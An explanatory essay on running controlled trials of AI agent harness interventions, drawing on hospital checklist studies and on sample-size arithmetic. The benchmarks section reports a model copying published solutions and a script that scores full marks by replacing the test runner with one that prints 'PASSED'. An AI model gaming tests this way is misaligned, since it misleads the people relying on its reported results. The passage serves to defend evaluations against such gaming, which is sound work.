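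An intervention can improve compliance without reducing harm, which is harder to count. In BetterBirth, practice improved greatly but deaths did not fall. Compliance figures can also be unreliable. *Impact of two bundles on central catheter-related bloodstream infection* (Padilla Fortunatti, 2017) reported 94.7% compliance with the rules for inserting catheters, but supervisors watched only 50.7% of the insertions. Depending on compliance in the unobserved insertions, the true rate could have been anywhere from 48% to 97%.

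Even the count of infections depends on how hard people look for them. A laboratory can confirm a bloodstream infection only if a doctor orders a blood culture, and Chopra and Shojania suspect that doctors who believe they have prevented infections order fewer cultures. A firm's count of an agent's errors has the same weakness if it relies on customers' complaints or the agent's own reports. The same graders should score the runs with and without the intervention, without knowing which are which.

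### A trial with agents

A firm can give an agent the same task twice, once with an intervention and once without, which a hospital can't do with a patient. The firm should run both versions on test copies in the same period and in random order, because a provider's default settings can shift between runs, as Vats and Golev (2026) warn in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*. Random assignment similarly removed the link between handoffs and difficult operations in HandiCAP.

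The two versions should differ in one component. If the firm adds a balance test, a new handoff note and a different reviewer together, it will learn whether the package works but not which part to keep. But changing one component at a time isn't always enough, because components can depend on each other, as *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) notes in a study of how coding agents are built. For example, a warning about a discarded field may be useless unless the note also includes an instruction for the next session to stop. If the firm suspects that two components are linked in this way, it can test all four combinations: neither, each alone, and both.

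If the firm migrates data regularly and wants to test the balance comparison after step 30, it should record four outcomes separately.

| Outcome | How to count it | Why it needs its own count |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Compare every field with a correct migration prepared in advance | Equal balances can't be the measure of success, since the intervention itself checks for them |
| Irreversible harm | Count attempts to delete the old copy while the new records are wrong | A run can succeed and still do damage elsewhere |
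| False alarms | Count the times the check stopped sound work | People start to ignore a check that does this often |
| Cost | Add up tokens, hours and staff time | A small gain may not be worth a doubled bill |

Irreversible harm is the hardest outcome to measure because it is rare. If a firm sees none in n runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so 200 such runs rule out only rates above roughly 1.5%. The firm can get more data by also counting the harmful actions that the harness blocked, which a hospital would call near misses.

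Runs that end because of a harness fault should stay in the count. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs succeed without a check, and that with it 60 succeed, 30 fail and 10 crash because the check pushed them past a time limit. Dropping the crashes would raise the success rate with the check from 60% to 67% and make a useless check look helpful. Vats and Golev count infrastructure failures as unsolved tasks, while Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, leave them out but count runs that hit a limit on time, steps or context. Either rule is defensible if the fault lay with the provider and affected both versions equally. When the cause is unclear, it's safer to count the run as a failure. If the harness supplies an answer after a crash, as Wang and colleagues found in one benchmark, that answer should never count as the agent's.

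### How many runs it takes

Suppose 40% of runs fail now, and the firm wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 31%, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. If all runs are independent, the number needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and 7.85 reflects the chosen error risks. The answer is about 440 runs per group, or 880 in all. A fall to 20% would take only about 80 per group, while a fall to 35.5%, half the original improvement, would take about 1,800.

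A firm with 44 tasks might run each one ten times to get a sample of 440. Those runs are not independent, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. Liu and Han found that a typical rerun changed the outcome on 13% of 45 hard programming tasks. Independent runs with an even chance of success would disagree on about half. The difference implies a correlation of roughly 0.7 between runs of the same task. By the formula for panels of judges, ten runs of one task are then worth about 1.4 independent runs. The 440 runs are therefore worth about 60 independent ones, and more repeats could not raise that above 63, so adding new tasks helps far more.

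Giving the same tasks to both groups turns this correlation into an advantage, since a task's difficulty affects both runs equally and cancels out. Difficulty can matter a great deal. The lowest-scoring system that Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, tested solved 87.2% of the full set of programming tasks but only 52.9% of a hard set of 51. An unpaired comparison could therefore mistake a difference between tasks for an effect of the intervention. In a paired trial, only the tasks with different outcomes carry information. If d is their share,

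number of tasks = 7.85 × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the intervention turns 14.5% of tasks from failures into successes and 5.5% from successes into failures, d is 20%, and the firm needs about 194 tasks. Running each task with and without the intervention takes 388 runs, compared with 880 for an unpaired trial. With only 40 tasks, the firm could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. Repeating runs helps more here than in an unpaired trial because it averages out luck on each task, but it doesn't show how the intervention would perform on other tasks.

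A single round of testing can be misleading, even with hundreds of tasks. Liu and Han tested one model in three harnesses on 445 tasks, and ran the whole test twice. In the first round, the harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, one harness scored a statistically significant 3.4 points below another. Over both rounds, the gap between those two was 1.8 points and not significant.

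### What controlled comparisons have found

Liu and Han tested seven models in three widely used harnesses and reran every model with nothing changed. On the hard tasks, switching harnesses changed 13% of outcomes, the same as a rerun, while switching models changed 26%. No harness was best for every model. One harness trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not resume replies that hit a length limit, but it led another harness by 14 points with a different model. Similarly, in PaperBench (2025), removing the option to finish early helped one model and hurt another.

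Several 2026 studies added or removed individual parts of an agent system. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, used a harness that shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) removed components one at a time, with five repeats. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared a bare agent with the same agent in a memory system that had not yet learned anything. *Harness Engineering* (2026) relays component results from Lin and colleagues.

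| Study | Change | Effect on tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Shortened old results and responded to stalls, in a small context window | From 43 to 72 of 169 |
| *Self-Designed Evaluators* | Removed a second attempt triggered by a fixed set of checks | Down 7.8 points, and lower in all five repeats |
| *Self-Designed Evaluators* | Removed memory | Down 6.4 points on average, but higher in two of five repeats |
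| Lin and colleagues, in *Harness Engineering* | Changed long-term memory, tools, middleware or the system prompt | Up 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points, and down 2.3 for the prompt |
| *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution* | Added an empty memory system | No measurable change in any of four models |
| Liu and Han | Removed the file-editing tools or the command line | Within one task of 45 |

The largest gains came where a component supplied something the agent lacked. Lewis's agents had a context window of about 20,000 tokens, far smaller than current models offer, so managing it well helped a great deal. Lewis also made two changes together, and their separate effects can't be worked out from the totals. The second attempt added 14.9 points on customer-service tasks but little in a simulated world of apps, where running the code already exposes many errors. That fits the earlier finding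 that agents recover best when their work can fail a test. The memory result shows the risk of relying on a single trial, because a team that ran only one of the five repeats could have concluded that memory was either useless or essential.

These results qualify a finding in Chen and colleagues' survey that a better harness lets the same model complete longer tasks. Chen and colleagues still consider it an open question how much of an agent's ability comes from the model and how much from the harness. For a capable model on self-contained programming tasks, the choice among good harnesses seems to matter little for success but can greatly affect cost. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, and under 10% more with others. Vats and Golev found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, while success rates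 differed by at most 8 points. A harness may also make results steadier without improving the best ones, as *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found on AI research tasks. Steadier results should be valuable to a firm that will run its migration only once.

### What benchmarks leave out

Public benchmarks are convenient for such trials, but their scores can be wrong. Dan and colleagues reviewed 731 programming tasks and had to repair or remove 480 of them. One leading model had copied the published solution from the internet on 351 tasks, and it solved only 237 of those again once the researchers blocked access. They also wrote a script that got full marks without solving any tasks, by replacing the program that ran the tests with one that printed "PASSED". A firm should therefore keep the agent from reaching the answers during test runs and grade the results on a clean machine that the agent has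 never used.

Repairing a benchmark also makes it less like real work. In 119 of the repaired tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something missing from the instructions, and engineers usually fixed it by adding the requirement. That is fair to the agent, but the billing run failed because of this kind of omission, and a benchmark with complete instructions can't measure how well an intervention handles such gaps. Most benchmarks also lack a clerk the agent could interrupt, customers it could email and old records it could lose. The best agents already solve 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired set, which leaves almost no room for an intervention to improve the results.

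The firm can build better tests from its own past migrations by restoring the original data on test copies and keeping the briefs as people wrote them, including their gaps. It should set aside some of these tasks until the final trial, because a checklist written after reading a failed run will do well on that run.

### Watching after adoption

*Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010) found that the lower infection rates in Michigan persisted for another 18 months. In BetterBirth, practice worsened once the coaching ended. England had no national count of catheter-related bloodstream infections when Matching Michigan began, and units varied widely in how they detected and reported them. Hospitals and public bodies responded in 2011 by starting work on a standard national surveillance system,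 according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*.

An agent's surroundings change much faster than a hospital's. Liu and Han cite research by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who found that popular harnesses get more than two releases a day. They also found that 35 consecutive releases of one harness, tested with a fixed model, brought no significant improvement and nearly doubled token use. The firm should keep the versions it uses fixed and rerun its paired test whenever it changes the model, harness or instructions. The rerun should include runs without the intervention, since a check that helped the old model may only slow down the new one.

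Live results take longer to show a change. If the firm completes 50 runs a month and 31% usually fail, it should expect about 15 or 16 failures, though anything from 9 to 22 could be chance. A return to a 40% failure rate would mean about 20 failures a month, which is within that range, so the firm might not notice for several months. It can find out sooner whether its checks still work by planting a few known errors in test runs each month, such as dropping a field that contains entries, and recording how many the checks catch and how many of those somebody then corrects.
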